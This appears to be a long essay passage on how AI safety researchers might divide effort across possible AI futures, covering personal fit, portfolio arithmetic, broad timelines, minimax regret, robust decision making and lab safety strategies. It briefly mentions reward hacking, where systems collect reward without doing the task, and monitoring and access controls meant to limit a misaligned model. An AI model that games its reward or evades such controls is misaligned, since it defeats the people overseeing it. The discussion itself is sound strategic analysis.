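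Researchers can also improve their estimates of their own skill without spending much time. 80,000 Hours recommends a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project lasting one to four weeks, and only after that a commitment of months or years. Someone who spent a month working on a late-AI scenario would learn a good deal about whether they are any good at it, but much less about whether Levin's multiplier should be 3 or 1.5.

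### Does fit favour popular futures?

80,000 Hours defines personal fit as how well someone expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field. A scenario that hardly anyone studies has no typical researcher, few experts to consult and no jobs to apply for. Researchers will therefore find it easier to show personal fit for scenarios that are already popular.

The best reply is to measure fit by how much useful work someone would do rather than by their rank. A mediocre researcher may be the best person available to study a future that nobody else is studying. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* similarly argues that an organisation may need a slightly below-average graphic designer more than the world needs its best expert on some company's obscure database.

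A researcher with ten papers on early-AI scenarios and none on late-AI scenarios knows how well she does at the first but has to guess about the second. Her record may also make the old topic look like a better fit than it is. When deep learning transformed AI research, researchers who stuck to their previous topics published more but with less impact, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). She could test her fit for the unfamiliar scenarios with a short trial project, but it will teach her less than a trial in an established field would, because there is nobody to judge the result.

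An advantage in a field can also shrink as more people join it. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* imagined someone who is 50% better than a colleague at operations and 75% better at research, but takes an operations job because the community is short of people there. If someone even better at operations then joins, the first person would do more good in research but can't easily switch. Early AI is attracting people quickly, so a researcher with only a slight advantage in it should expect to lose that advantage.

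### Fit as an excuse

People tend to be good at what they enjoy, which makes it easy to call a preference "fit". Kokotajlo's respondent may have been right about his talent for new paradigms, but he was judging himself, and he picked the future in which his kind of work mattered most.

The hiring research gives some reason to doubt people's own judgment of their fit. Interest in the work correlates with performance at only 0.24, and unstructured interviews, which 80,000 Hours considers the closest thing to trusting one's gut, predict performance less well. Among people already doing a job, years of experience predict almost nothing about performance, so long experience with a topic is weak evidence of being especially good at it. To guard against wishful thinking, 80,000 Hours suggests averaging the opinions of five or more experts.

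People who follow their comparative advantage often have to do work they would rather not do. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of Allison, who has a doctorate in machine learning but cares most about animal suffering, and Bettina, an economist and former animal activist who now thinks AI matters far more. Each would do better work on the other's cause, so the post argues that they should swap. It acknowledges that people rarely do this, and it answers worries about motivation by saying that many people have already changed causes at least once.

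Another comment under the post raises a more basic worry: if everyone should do whatever fits them best, there is no point in advising anyone about which problems matter. 80,000 Hours avoids this problem by advising people to find several high-impact options first and then choose among them by fit. A researcher should therefore drop the futures where probability and influence are too low for any plausible advantage to compensate, even if she would enjoy studying them. Among the rest, enjoyment deserves some weight, because research takes years and people rarely persist with work they dislike.

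## The case for spreading effort across many futures

Personal fit can help one researcher choose a future to study, but it doesn't ensure that the whole field is well distributed. AI safety researchers tend to have similar training and read the same forecasts, so many of them will pick the same future. People who favour spreading effort want somebody working on every reasonably likely future. Nobody knows which future will come, as they usually argue, but that uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading effort. The better argument is that an extra researcher on a crowded future adds little, and how far the field should spread depends on how quickly the contribution of each extra researcher shrinks.

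### Covering the assumptions

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) gives an early version of the argument. Safety researchers at the time were trying to protect people from systems that did not yet exist. Nobody knew how those systems would be designed, so every team had to make assumptions about them. Krakovna wanted different teams to make different assumptions. Some of their work would turn out to be useless, but at least some of the teams would be more likely to be right.

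The assumption she discussed most was how similar future AI would be to the AI of 2017. Researchers who expect it to be similar can learn a lot by experimenting on current systems. For example, AI systems that learn from rewards sometimes find ways to collect the reward without doing the task, and more capable systems of the same kind will probably find cleverer ways. Researchers who don't expect this similarity have more reason to do theory and work out from first principles what would make any system safe. Teams also differed over whether to define a safety concept directly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and over whether advanced AI would be one unified system or many separate parts, some of which could check the others.

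Krakovna then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were working on. Her list included AI moderately similar to current systems, less popular learning algorithms, and AI made of separate parts. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work, easily met this standard because no other group shared its combination of assumptions, though its research was controversial. She also urged grantmakers to keep funding researchers with varied backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of rejecting poor proposals and then holding a lottery among the rest.

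Her survey cited research that used human feedback to teach an AI system to do a backflip, an example of a goal that is hard to specify directly. Learning from human feedback has since become very important. Six years after the survey, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) named it as one of the techniques that would be largely sufficient for alignment if the problem turned out to be easy.

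The weakness of Krakovna's test is that it accounts for probability only through the word "reasonable". A field of a few hundred people can't cover every reasonable combination of assumptions, so researchers need to know how many people should work on each one, and when nobody should.

### The comparison with investors

By 2022, supporters of a portfolio of approaches were borrowing an argument from finance. An investor who puts everything into the share with the highest expected return may lose it all, so sensible investors spread their money and accept a slightly lower average return. Similarly, a field that puts everyone on the most promising approach has no alternative ready if that approach fails.

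But people trying to prevent a catastrophe lack one reason that investors have to dislike variance. Losing half of one's savings usually hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, so it makes sense for investors to give up some return for safety. Suppose a funder wants to prevent an AI takeover and can pay for one of two programmes. The first would certainly lower the chance of takeover by 2 percentage points. The second has a 50% chance of lowering it by 5 points and otherwise does nothing. The second is riskier, but it lowers the chance by 2.5 points on average, so takeover is less likely if the funder chooses it. Since a takeover either happens or doesn't, the funder has no reason to accept a smaller average reduction in its probability just to be certain of the reduction's size.

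The objection refutes the argument from finance. But it doesn't follow that the field should concentrate on one future, because spreading effort across several may still be best even for someone who cares only about expected benefit.

### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Suppose there are two possible futures, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and 100 researchers who are equally good at working on either. Work on one future is useless in the other. If a future arrives, the *n* researchers who prepared for it turn out to have produced √*n* units of useful work. Four researchers therefore produce twice as much as one, and a hundred produce ten times as much. With *n* researchers on the first future, the expected output is

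**0.7√*n* + 0.3√(100 − *n*)**

If everyone works on the first future, this comes to 7. Moving one person to the second future loses about 0.035 there and gains 0.3, so the move is clearly worth making. Further moves gain less and less, and the field should stop when one more researcher would add the same amount to either future. The contribution of an extra researcher to a group of *n* is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so the two are equal when

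**0.7/√*n* = 0.3/√(100 − *n*)**

The ratio of the two groups is then (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which puts about 84 researchers on the first future and 16 on the second. This split raises expected output to 7.6, 9% more than with everyone on the first future, so it is the better choice in this example even though nobody is averse to risk.

The result depends on the square root, though. Other assumptions about returns give very different splits:

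| Output of *n* researchers | Best split | Gain over putting everyone on the first future |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 + *n*) | 70 to 30 | 24% |
| √*n* | 84 to 16 | 9% |
| *n* to the power 0.8 | 99 to 1 | 0.3% |
| *n* | 100 to 0 | None |
| *n*² | 100 to 0 | None |

If returns to research are logarithmic, they diminish quickly, and the best share of researchers for each future equals that future's probability. If returns are linear, the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first, so moving anyone to the less likely future lowers expected output. Increasing returns strengthen the case for concentrating on the likelier future.

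A field doesn't need to get its proportions exactly right. With square-root returns, a split of 70 to 30 produces only 1.5% less than the best split of 84 to 16. But the best split changes substantially with the probabilities. If the first future's probability rises from 70% to 80%, its best share rises from 84 researchers to 94. If the probability falls to 60%, the best share falls to 69.

Influence works the same way as probability. If each unit of work did twice as much good in the second future, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.6, and the best split would be 58 to 42. (The multiplier must leave out neglectedness here, since the square root already accounts for crowding.)

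The model also puts a rough number on Krakovna's "reasonable". At the best split, one more researcher on either of the two main futures adds an expected gain of about 0.038 units. The first researcher on an unstudied third future adds one unit if that future arrives, so the expected gain equals its probability. A field of 100 should therefore assign someone to an unstudied future if it is more than about 4% likely, and skip less likely ones unless influence in them is unusually high. For a field of 400, the threshold is about 2%.

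### Futures that need a critical mass

In the square-root model, the first person to study a future is the most productive. This is often unrealistic, because research is very hard without colleagues to discuss it with. Returns probably increase for the first few people and diminish later, but nobody knows where the turning point is for AI safety, which is still a small field compared with machine learning as a whole. Some work may also be worth little until it is complete. For example, an alignment technique that is nearly good enough for a very capable system might not reduce the risk at all.

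Suppose there are two possible futures, each needing 40 researchers to produce anything useful, and that having more than 40 makes no difference. A field of 100 can then prepare fully for both. If each needs 60, the field can prepare for only one and should choose the more likely one, since splitting researchers equally would achieve nothing. So the need for a critical mass doesn't always favour concentrating on one future, but it does rule out spreading people so thinly that no group can function.

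A funder may be better placed than a single researcher to start work on a neglected future, because one researcher working alone may accomplish little, while ten people hired at once may accomplish a lot. The 4% rule therefore gives too much weight to unlikely futures where one person can't do much alone.

### Joining a lopsided field

A single researcher adds too little to noticeably change the returns to work on either future, so she does best by putting all her time into whichever is currently better for her. This holds even when the field as a whole does best by splitting its effort between them.

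Suppose the field currently has 95 people on the likelier future and 5 on the other. With square-root returns, a small amount of extra work is worth 1.9 times as much on the neglected future, despite its lower probability:

**(0.3/√5) ÷ (0.7/√95) ≈ 1.9**

The next researcher should therefore join the 5 unless she is about 1.9 times as productive on the popular future. (The exact figure for a whole person is nearer 1.8, because one person is a large addition to a group of five.) If the split were 90 to 10, being about 1.3 times as productive on the popular future would be enough reason to work on it. At 84 to 16, adding a researcher to either future is almost equally valuable, so she should choose the one where she does her best work.

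Someone who already advises a leading AI company could easily have an advantage of 1.9 on early AI. Most recent entrants to the field lack this access, so the argument for joining the 5 applies more strongly to them.

A researcher choosing between futures should compare how many people will have worked on each by the time it arrives, which may differ a lot from how many work on it today. Suppose the neglected future is late AI, and another 45 people will take it up in the next decade whatever she does. The relevant split is then 95 to 50, and extra work on the likelier future is worth about 1.7 times as much as extra work on late AI, so she should make the opposite choice from the one today's split suggests. Early work on late AI can still be worth more than this comparison implies if it shapes what later arrivals do.

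### Broad timelines

Ord applies the portfolio argument to the date when transformative AI arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that people should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and accept that they are broad. Well-informed experts disagree widely, so anyone with a narrow range of dates has to believe that most of the others are badly wrong. Many of those experts are also very unsure. For example, Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of early dates, thought AI was most likely to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

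Ord's own 80% interval is even wider, extending to 100 years. In his later interview with Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Spreading effort can gain more when no future dominates. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later terms. With square-root returns, the best shares of effort are roughly 28%, 44%, 6% and 21%, in the same order. The expected output is 50% higher than if everyone prepared for the next term, compared with a gain of 9% in the example with two futures.

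These shares depend on treating everything after the third term as one future. If it were three futures of 8% each that needed entirely different work, their combined share would fall from 21% to 8%. The dividing lines should therefore come where work for one future stops being useful for the next, and elections are only a rough guide to that.

Ord gives reasons to expect work aimed at 2035 to differ from work aimed at 2028. By 2035, a financial crash might have destroyed the current leaders in AI. American restrictions on chip exports might have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets many of its chips. High unemployment could also have made voters much keener to regulate AI.

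He therefore advises people to be more open to plans that could not work today and less keen on plans tailored to today's details. He also advises them to be slower to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, and to spend less time following daily AI news. A researcher who took this advice would have to do more than extend a current project by seven years.

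### Is a slow project still worth starting?

Many valuable projects take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or doing a doctorate. Ord's best example is writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, on existential risk, in 2020, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. It takes about five years to plan a book, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and have it widely read. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the risk of coming too late would reduce a new book's expected value by only about 20%.

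The calculation relies heavily on Ord's dates. With a median of 2030, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, a book begun in early 2026 would lose at least half its value. Direct work is also more valuable now because it is more neglected, and Ord thinks this advantage sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If this made direct work 1.5 times as valuable, the book would need to be almost 1.9 times as good as the direct work it replaced (1.5 ÷ 0.8).

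Some projects would pass that test. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that projects needing five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time. His examples include Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. He and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Another example is the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found when Ord met him ten years before writing the essay. It now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have very large benefits, but they are all successes. To know how often such projects are worth starting, one would also have to count the similar projects that failed.

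### Hedging or betting

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against early AI, because the world is least prepared for it. By hedging he means giving early AI somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly, and that they may have gone further and bet on early AI, at the expense of preparing for AI that arrives later. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what the field is working on. Greenblatt replied that most of the effort should go to early AI.

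A field that puts most of its effort into one future isn't necessarily gambling on it. For example, if early AI has a 70% chance and the same amount of work does twice as much good there as in a late-AI future, and if benefit grows with the square root of effort, then the best split puts about 96% of effort into early AI and 4% into late AI. This split maximises expected benefit, though it would probably seem reckless to someone who looked only at how many people work on each future.

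Ord's own probabilities give a very different answer. If transformative AI has a 20% chance of coming within five years and an 80% chance of coming later, a multiplier of 3 for early work makes the weights 0.6 and 0.8. The best share for early AI is then only 36%. Even that is on the high side, because Levin's figure of 3 already includes some credit for neglectedness. So two people can agree about diminishing returns and still disagree about whether the field focuses too much on early AI. They need to settle the probabilities first, and recent forecasts have moved towards earlier dates.

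### Information, caution and mistaken estimates

Work on a neglected future can also be valuable for what it teaches the rest of the field. Suppose 100 researchers can each produce one unit a year on a familiar problem. A second problem has a 20% chance of yielding three units per researcher every year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. Its expected yield is only 0.6 units per researcher a year, and returns on both problems are linear, so if only one year mattered, everyone should work on the familiar problem.

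Over ten years, that would produce 1,000 units. But if ten people spent the first year on the second problem and found out whether it was productive, the field could expect about 1,356 units over the same period. It would produce 4 fewer units in the first year, on average, in exchange for a one-in-five chance to triple everyone's output from then on. This reason for spreading effort holds despite the objection about variance, and it doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

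Testing whether researchers can make progress on a future is useful only if there is time to act on the answer, so this reason for spreading effort is weaker for AI that arrives within a year or two. Such a test also tells researchers little about whether that future will happen. For example, ten people who spend a year preparing for AI in 2045 won't learn much about whether AI will come in 2028.

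Uncertainty about the probabilities is a much weaker reason to spread effort. Someone who finds it equally believable that the first future has a 50% or a 90% chance should plan with the average, 70%, which gives the same 84 to 16 split as before. Doubt changes the best split only if it changes the average, for example when people conclude that they have been overconfident about the future they favour.

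Fear of feeling terrible about having prepared for the wrong future is not a good reason to spread effort either. Ord is a prominent defender of a broad portfolio, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he counts it as a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret instead of to maximise impact. His argument about the book is consistent with that, since he accepts a 1 in 5 chance that he will wish he had done something else.

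Some kinds of caution do pass the test, because failures can limit what people can do later. A funder whose projects all fail may lose its donors. Ord worries that people who warn about early AI will lose credibility if many years pass without dramatic effects, and so have less influence when AI does arrive. A field that staked its reputation on AI arriving by 2028 would be in a worse position in 2035 if it hadn't, and calculations of expected benefit should include that loss of influence.

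Another common argument is that safety depends on many factors at once, so neglecting any one of them could waste the work done on the others. For example, a safety technique is useless if no company adopts it, and a company that wants to be safe can't do much without a technique. This is a good reason to spread effort across the tasks that a single future requires, but not across different futures, because only one of them will happen. If AI comes early, failing to prepare for late AI won't have made the preparations for early AI any less useful.

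### Anthropic's portfolio

Some organisations are large enough to hold a portfolio of their own. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it was taking a portfolio approach to the difficulty of alignment, because it found even the near-term behaviour of AI systems hard to predict. It described different work for each of its three cases:

- If alignment was easy, its safety research would mostly speed up beneficial uses of AI, and it might shift effort towards helping policymakers with problems such as job losses and changes in international power.
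- In the intermediate case, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems. Improving existing training methods might be enough at the easier end, while at the harder end its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a model computes its answers from its internal workings.
- If alignment was practically impossible, it would gather evidence of that and raise the alarm, so that governments and other institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

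Anthropic weighted its portfolio toward the intermediate cases because it expected safety research to make the most difference there, which is an argument from influence. It also hoped to use the same research in all three cases. Better ways to test whether a system is safe could reassure people if alignment was easy and prove the danger if alignment was impossible.

A portfolio like this works best if its owner can find out in time which scenario is real and move people to work on it. Anthropic warned that this might not be possible, since the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence to rule that out.

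In 2023 Anthropic also promised to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The change is consistent with the plan to gather evidence and raise the alarm, but it makes the pessimistic part of the portfolio rely more on persuading others to act.

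On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called for laws that would let regulators block a model's training, as well as its release, if they judged the risks unacceptable. Under such laws, Anthropic would no longer have to choose between stopping alone and continuing because its competitors had not stopped.

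## The case for work that holds up whichever future comes

Robust work is meant to be useful whichever future comes. Anthropic, for example, hoped that some of its research would be useful however hard alignment turned out to be. A government does robust work when it trains staff to evaluate AI systems because it will need them whether powerful AI comes in 2028 or 2045. It could also hedge with a portfolio, by paying one team to prepare for 2028 and another to prepare for 2045, but most projects in a portfolio are useful in only one future and will turn out to have been unnecessary.

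A single researcher can't study many scenarios at once, so her main way to hedge is to choose work that holds up in any of them. Many supporters of this approach also distrust the probabilities that the other approaches rely on, and want a way to choose without them.

### Deep uncertainty

The term comes from long-range policy planning. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call uncertainty deep when analysts don't know, or the people making a decision can't agree on, one or more of these:

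- how the main forces shaping the future affect one another
- how likely the possible values of the key variables are
- how to value the possible outcomes

AI meets all three conditions. Researchers disagree about whether automating AI research would lead to a rapid takeoff, and their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. Greenblatt and Forethought also disagree about how much effort should go to improving futures without a takeover.

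*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes deep uncertainty from milder kinds. Someone choosing a supermarket queue can estimate the odds well enough. Someone who keeps an umbrella in the car may not know the chance of rain, but one cheap precaution covers the few possibilities. Uncertainty is deep when there are too many plausible futures to handle in these ways, or when people know only that they don't know. In the table, Levin treats the arrival of AI like the supermarket queue, as something whose odds can be estimated well enough.

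The Channel Tunnel is their example of what can happen when planners ignore uncertainty. Most forecasts of passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry companies. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than forecast. Adding a margin of error to a forecast doesn't help much if its model leaves out a major competitor.

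### Choosing by regret

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two steps for choosing without probabilities. The first, which is easy, is to drop any option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse. The second is to choose among the rest, which is hard because different options are best in different futures, so there is no single best way to choose.

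One common rule is minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between what it achieves there and what the best option for that future would have achieved. The rule is to find each option's largest regret and choose the option for which that figure is smallest. Suppose a researcher has three options, with these invented payoffs:

| | Payoff if AI is early | Payoff if AI is late | Largest regret |
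|---|---|---|---|
| Early-AI work | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Late-AI work | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| General work | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If she works on early AI and AI comes late, she gets 2 when she could have had 9, so her regret is 7. General work falls short of the best option by 4 if AI is early and by 3 if it is late. Its largest regret is 4, the smallest among the three options, so general work is best by this rule.

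Expected value gives a less favourable answer. If the probability of early AI is *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- early-AI work: **2 + 8*p***
- late-AI work: **9 − 8*p***
- general work: **6**

General work has the highest expected value only if *p* is between 37.5% and 50%. Someone who put the chance of early AI at 80% could expect 8.4 from early-AI work. If she followed the regret rule, she would expect 2.4 less, a reduction of more than a quarter.

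General work looks better to someone who can't settle on a single probability. Suppose she thinks any probability from 30% to 60% is defensible. Over that range, general work is never more than 0.8 below the best option, while early-AI work can fall as much as 2.2 below it and late-AI work as much as 2.6.

This depends on general work being fairly valuable. If its value were 7 instead of 6, it would have the highest expected value for any probability between 25% and 62.5%. If its value were less than 5.5, it would never have the highest expected value.

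If returns were constant, a field that put half its people on early AI and half on late AI would get 5.5 in either future, less than the 6 it would get from general work. With the square-root returns of the earlier examples, half the people produce about 71% as much as everyone would, so the same split gets about 7.8 in either future, well above the 6 from putting everyone on general work. A whole field therefore has less reason than a single researcher to prefer robust work.

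Minimax regret also has the odd feature that adding an option the researcher rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose someone offers her a gamble that pays 14 if AI is early and nothing if it is late. Its largest regret is 9, so she turns it down. But the best possible payoff if AI is early is now 14, which raises the largest regret of general work to 8. The largest regret of early-AI work is still 7, so minimax regret now favors switching to early-AI work.

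The robust option isn't always the moderate one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy across 100 possible states of the world. Accounting for uncertainty about the models led to faster cuts in emissions.

### Robust decision making

Real decisions have far more than two possible futures. Lempert and colleagues developed a method called robust decision making, in which analysts use computers to test strategies in hundreds to millions of scenarios. It has five main steps:

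1. The people making the decision list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways these might interact, and how they will measure success.
2. Analysts simulate each strategy in a large number of plausible futures.
3. They look for the conditions under which each strategy fails.
4. They compare the strategies, and work out how likely those conditions would have to be for a different strategy to be better.
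5. They use the results to design better strategies, and test those too.

Robalino and Lempert used an early version to compare four climate policies: doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, and a tax with subsidies. They ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs for 1,611 futures that fitted the historical record from 1950 to 2000. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone consistently did worse than the other two policies. The tax alone did slightly better than the combination if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise, the combination did much better. They then searched by computer for futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none.

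This approach lets people agree on a strategy without first agreeing on a forecast. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) thinks it could help repair the conversation among policy experts, decision-makers and the public in a fast-changing world.

Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning that they include a plan for how they will be revised. When Lempert and colleagues tested strategies for sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust. Sarma and colleagues recommend adaptive strategies for AI too. They say governments should decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

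A full analysis takes a lot of resources. Marchau and colleagues think it is most likely to be worthwhile when uncertainty is deep, there are many policies to choose from, and the system is too complex for experts to judge by intuition. A government planning its response to AI probably meets all three conditions. A doctoral student choosing among three topics has too few options to need thousands of simulations, though she could still draw up a small table of regrets.

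### Few applications to AI so far

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal, suggests building software that AI policy organisations could use for robust decision making. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. It gives the example of preparing for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The right response might depend on whether Taiwan's chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government will restrict exports of chip-making machines. These factors combine in too many ways to work through by hand.

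The main difficulty is finding data to constrain the model. Robalino and Lempert could use fifty years of economic data to rule out unrealistic futures, but nobody has data on how governments behave when AI can do most research. The author also points out that organisations relying on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. At present their plans differ, so if an event catches one unprepared, another may be ready. A shared tool for finding robust strategies could make the field's plans less diverse.

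Adaptive plans also need warning signs that appear early enough. If companies and governments keep their progress secret for as long as they can, the signs may appear only when it is already time to act.

Sarma and colleagues take a less computational approach and list investments that should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to last because they strengthen institutions instead of betting on a particular type of AI. They also concede that if transformative AI arrives within one to four years, much of this preparation may come too late. The investments are therefore robust only if governments have enough time to make them.

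### Three ways to build scenarios

Most scenario planning for AI uses fewer futures and less computing. Corin Katzke's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis compares several methods, each with its own weakness.

The simplest way to lay out scenarios is a grid, such as one that combines dates with levels of alignment difficulty. Thinking through every cell becomes impractical beyond about four to six parameters, so a grid small enough to use leaves out a lot that could matter.

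Kilian and colleagues' four scenarios cover many more parameters, but they describe clusters of expert forecasts, so they are only as reliable as the experts. This is a serious weakness for anyone who turned to scenarios because they didn't trust forecasts.

Clarke and colleagues instead drew a causal map of how 26 parameters, each with its own sub-parameters, affect one another and the chance of an existential catastrophe. A planner can treat a policy as a change to one parameter and trace its effect on the risk, which the other methods don't show directly. However, the map takes a lot of work, and a mistake in one link can distort everything that follows from it.

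Whichever method planners use, they need to decide what would count as success. The review recommends testing strategies against "theories of victory", accounts of how people might avoid an existential catastrophe. Strong international regulation could help in many scenarios, while some other routes work only if alignment is technically easy. The review adds that holding the risk at a low level isn't enough, since a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 63% over a century.

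Scenarios also go out of date as AI and politics change. Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal scenario analysis group for AI safety* suggests a permanent group that would look for important changes over the next five years or so and advise organisations on how to prepare.

### Testing a policy against a detailed story

A general recommendation can sound robust just because nobody has worked out what it would involve. Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo propose a test for this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025). Someone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives.

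Some proposals turn out to be what Turner and Kokotajlo call applause lights, appeals to values that nobody opposes. For example, a call for democratic, multinational development of AI sounds good, but its supporter may not have decided who would control the system. Other proposals don't address the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a leading American company must choose between continuing with an AI system that may be misaligned and letting a Chinese rival catch up. They argue that a law making AI companies liable for harm would do little at that point, though it might have prevented some risky releases earlier.

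The test also changed their own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised that neither country would be able to check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for this didn't exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop it, and gave this work a higher priority in their actual recommendations.

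Passing the test once shows only that a policy would help in one future. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this, and say policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. They also warn that people find a future more likely once they have imagined it in detail. To test robustness, one would have to repeat the exercise with quite different scenarios, preferably written by people who don't expect the policy to work. CFG offers its five scenarios for this kind of testing, and they range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

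The AI Futures Project later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario about how to delay superintelligence. According to the law and national security site Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Such a plan could work under many assumptions about the technology but still depend heavily on politics.

### Safety measures that can be ready at any time

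In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind tries to do safety research that will be useful no matter when powerful AI arrives. They are very unsure when that will be but consider 2030 plausible, so they want an "anytime" approach that lets them put safety measures in place quickly whenever they are needed. In practice, they concentrate on measures that fit easily into current ways of training and running AI models.

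An anytime approach is a good hedge against AI arriving early but a weaker one against a change in technology. Measures designed for today's models may be of little use if later AI works quite differently, and the later AI arrives, the more likely that is. If AI does arrive late, DeepMind may also wish it had put more into other approaches, which might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, though it is unclear whether they would be ready in time.

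DeepMind's approach also assumes that AI won't make large jumps in ability without correspondingly large increases in computing power and research effort. Progress could still be very fast, because AI might do more and more of the research. But if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human workers, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

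Plans that rely on many assumptions are fragile even when each assumption is reasonable. If a plan needs eight things to go right, and each has an independent 90% chance, the plan has a 43% chance of working. Backup routes can make up for this. Three independent routes with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. The chance is lower if all three depend on the same doubtful assumption.

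DeepMind's plan has a backup of this kind. Its researchers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm it could do if it turns out misaligned. This makes the plan a small portfolio, but both measures depend on AI capabilities not jumping suddenly.

### Vagueness and hidden probabilities

Critics can fairly complain that much robust work is vague. "Improve international coordination" is hard to object to in any future, partly because it commits no one to anything. Supporters can answer this by saying what a project would deliver in each future. A government team that evaluates AI systems might produce useful safety tests if AI arrives in 2028. If AI arrives in 2045 instead, those tests would be obsolete, but the government would still have experienced staff. Training staff is therefore the robust part of the project, and a funder who wants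 robustness should pay for more training and fewer tests.

The other complaint is that people who claim to avoid probabilities are hiding them. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving one out is much like giving it a probability of zero. A reader of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post about applying these methods, objected that this choice is arbitrary. The author conceded the point but replied that there are methods for finding relevant scenarios and that some judgement is unavoidable.

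Averaging regret across futures also implicitly assigns them probabilities. In the earlier table, early-AI work and general work tie with an average regret of 3.5 because a simple average gives early and late AI equal weight. If someone splits late AI into two futures, around 2035 and around 2045, with the same payoffs in each, early AI gets only a third of the weight. Late-AI work then has the lowest average regret, even though only the list of futures has changed.

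Refusing to give probabilities can also backfire. According to Marchau and colleagues, some people in debates about climate change argue that if scientists don't assign probabilities to scenarios, non-experts will supply their own, less well-informed ones. But Dominitz and Manski argue that researchers who choose a probability distribution without a credible basis mislead both themselves and their audience.

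Robust decision making partly avoids this dilemma because its users bring in probabilities at the end and need only rough ones. The researcher in the example only has to judge whether the chance of early AI is below 37.5%, above 50% or somewhere in between. That is much easier than estimating the exact chance, but it still requires a judgment about probability, and that judgment may count against general work. If recent forecasts convinced her that the chance of early AI was 80%, she should choose general work only if it achieved more than 8.4, which is 84% of what early-AI work would achieve if AI came early. Training government evaluators might meet that standard, but another report calling for better coordination probably wouldn't.

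## Whether early or late AI gives researchers more influence

Few projects are equally useful whenever AI arrives, so even a researcher who prefers robust work needs some idea of when her work could do the most good. She has to compare how much a year of work would improve the outcome if AI came early with how much it would if AI came late, and then consider how likely each date is. Levin and Greenblatt think the work would help more if AI came early. MacAskill and Taylor, in their January 2026 note for Forethought, think this is true for some people and goals but not for others.

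### What early AI offers

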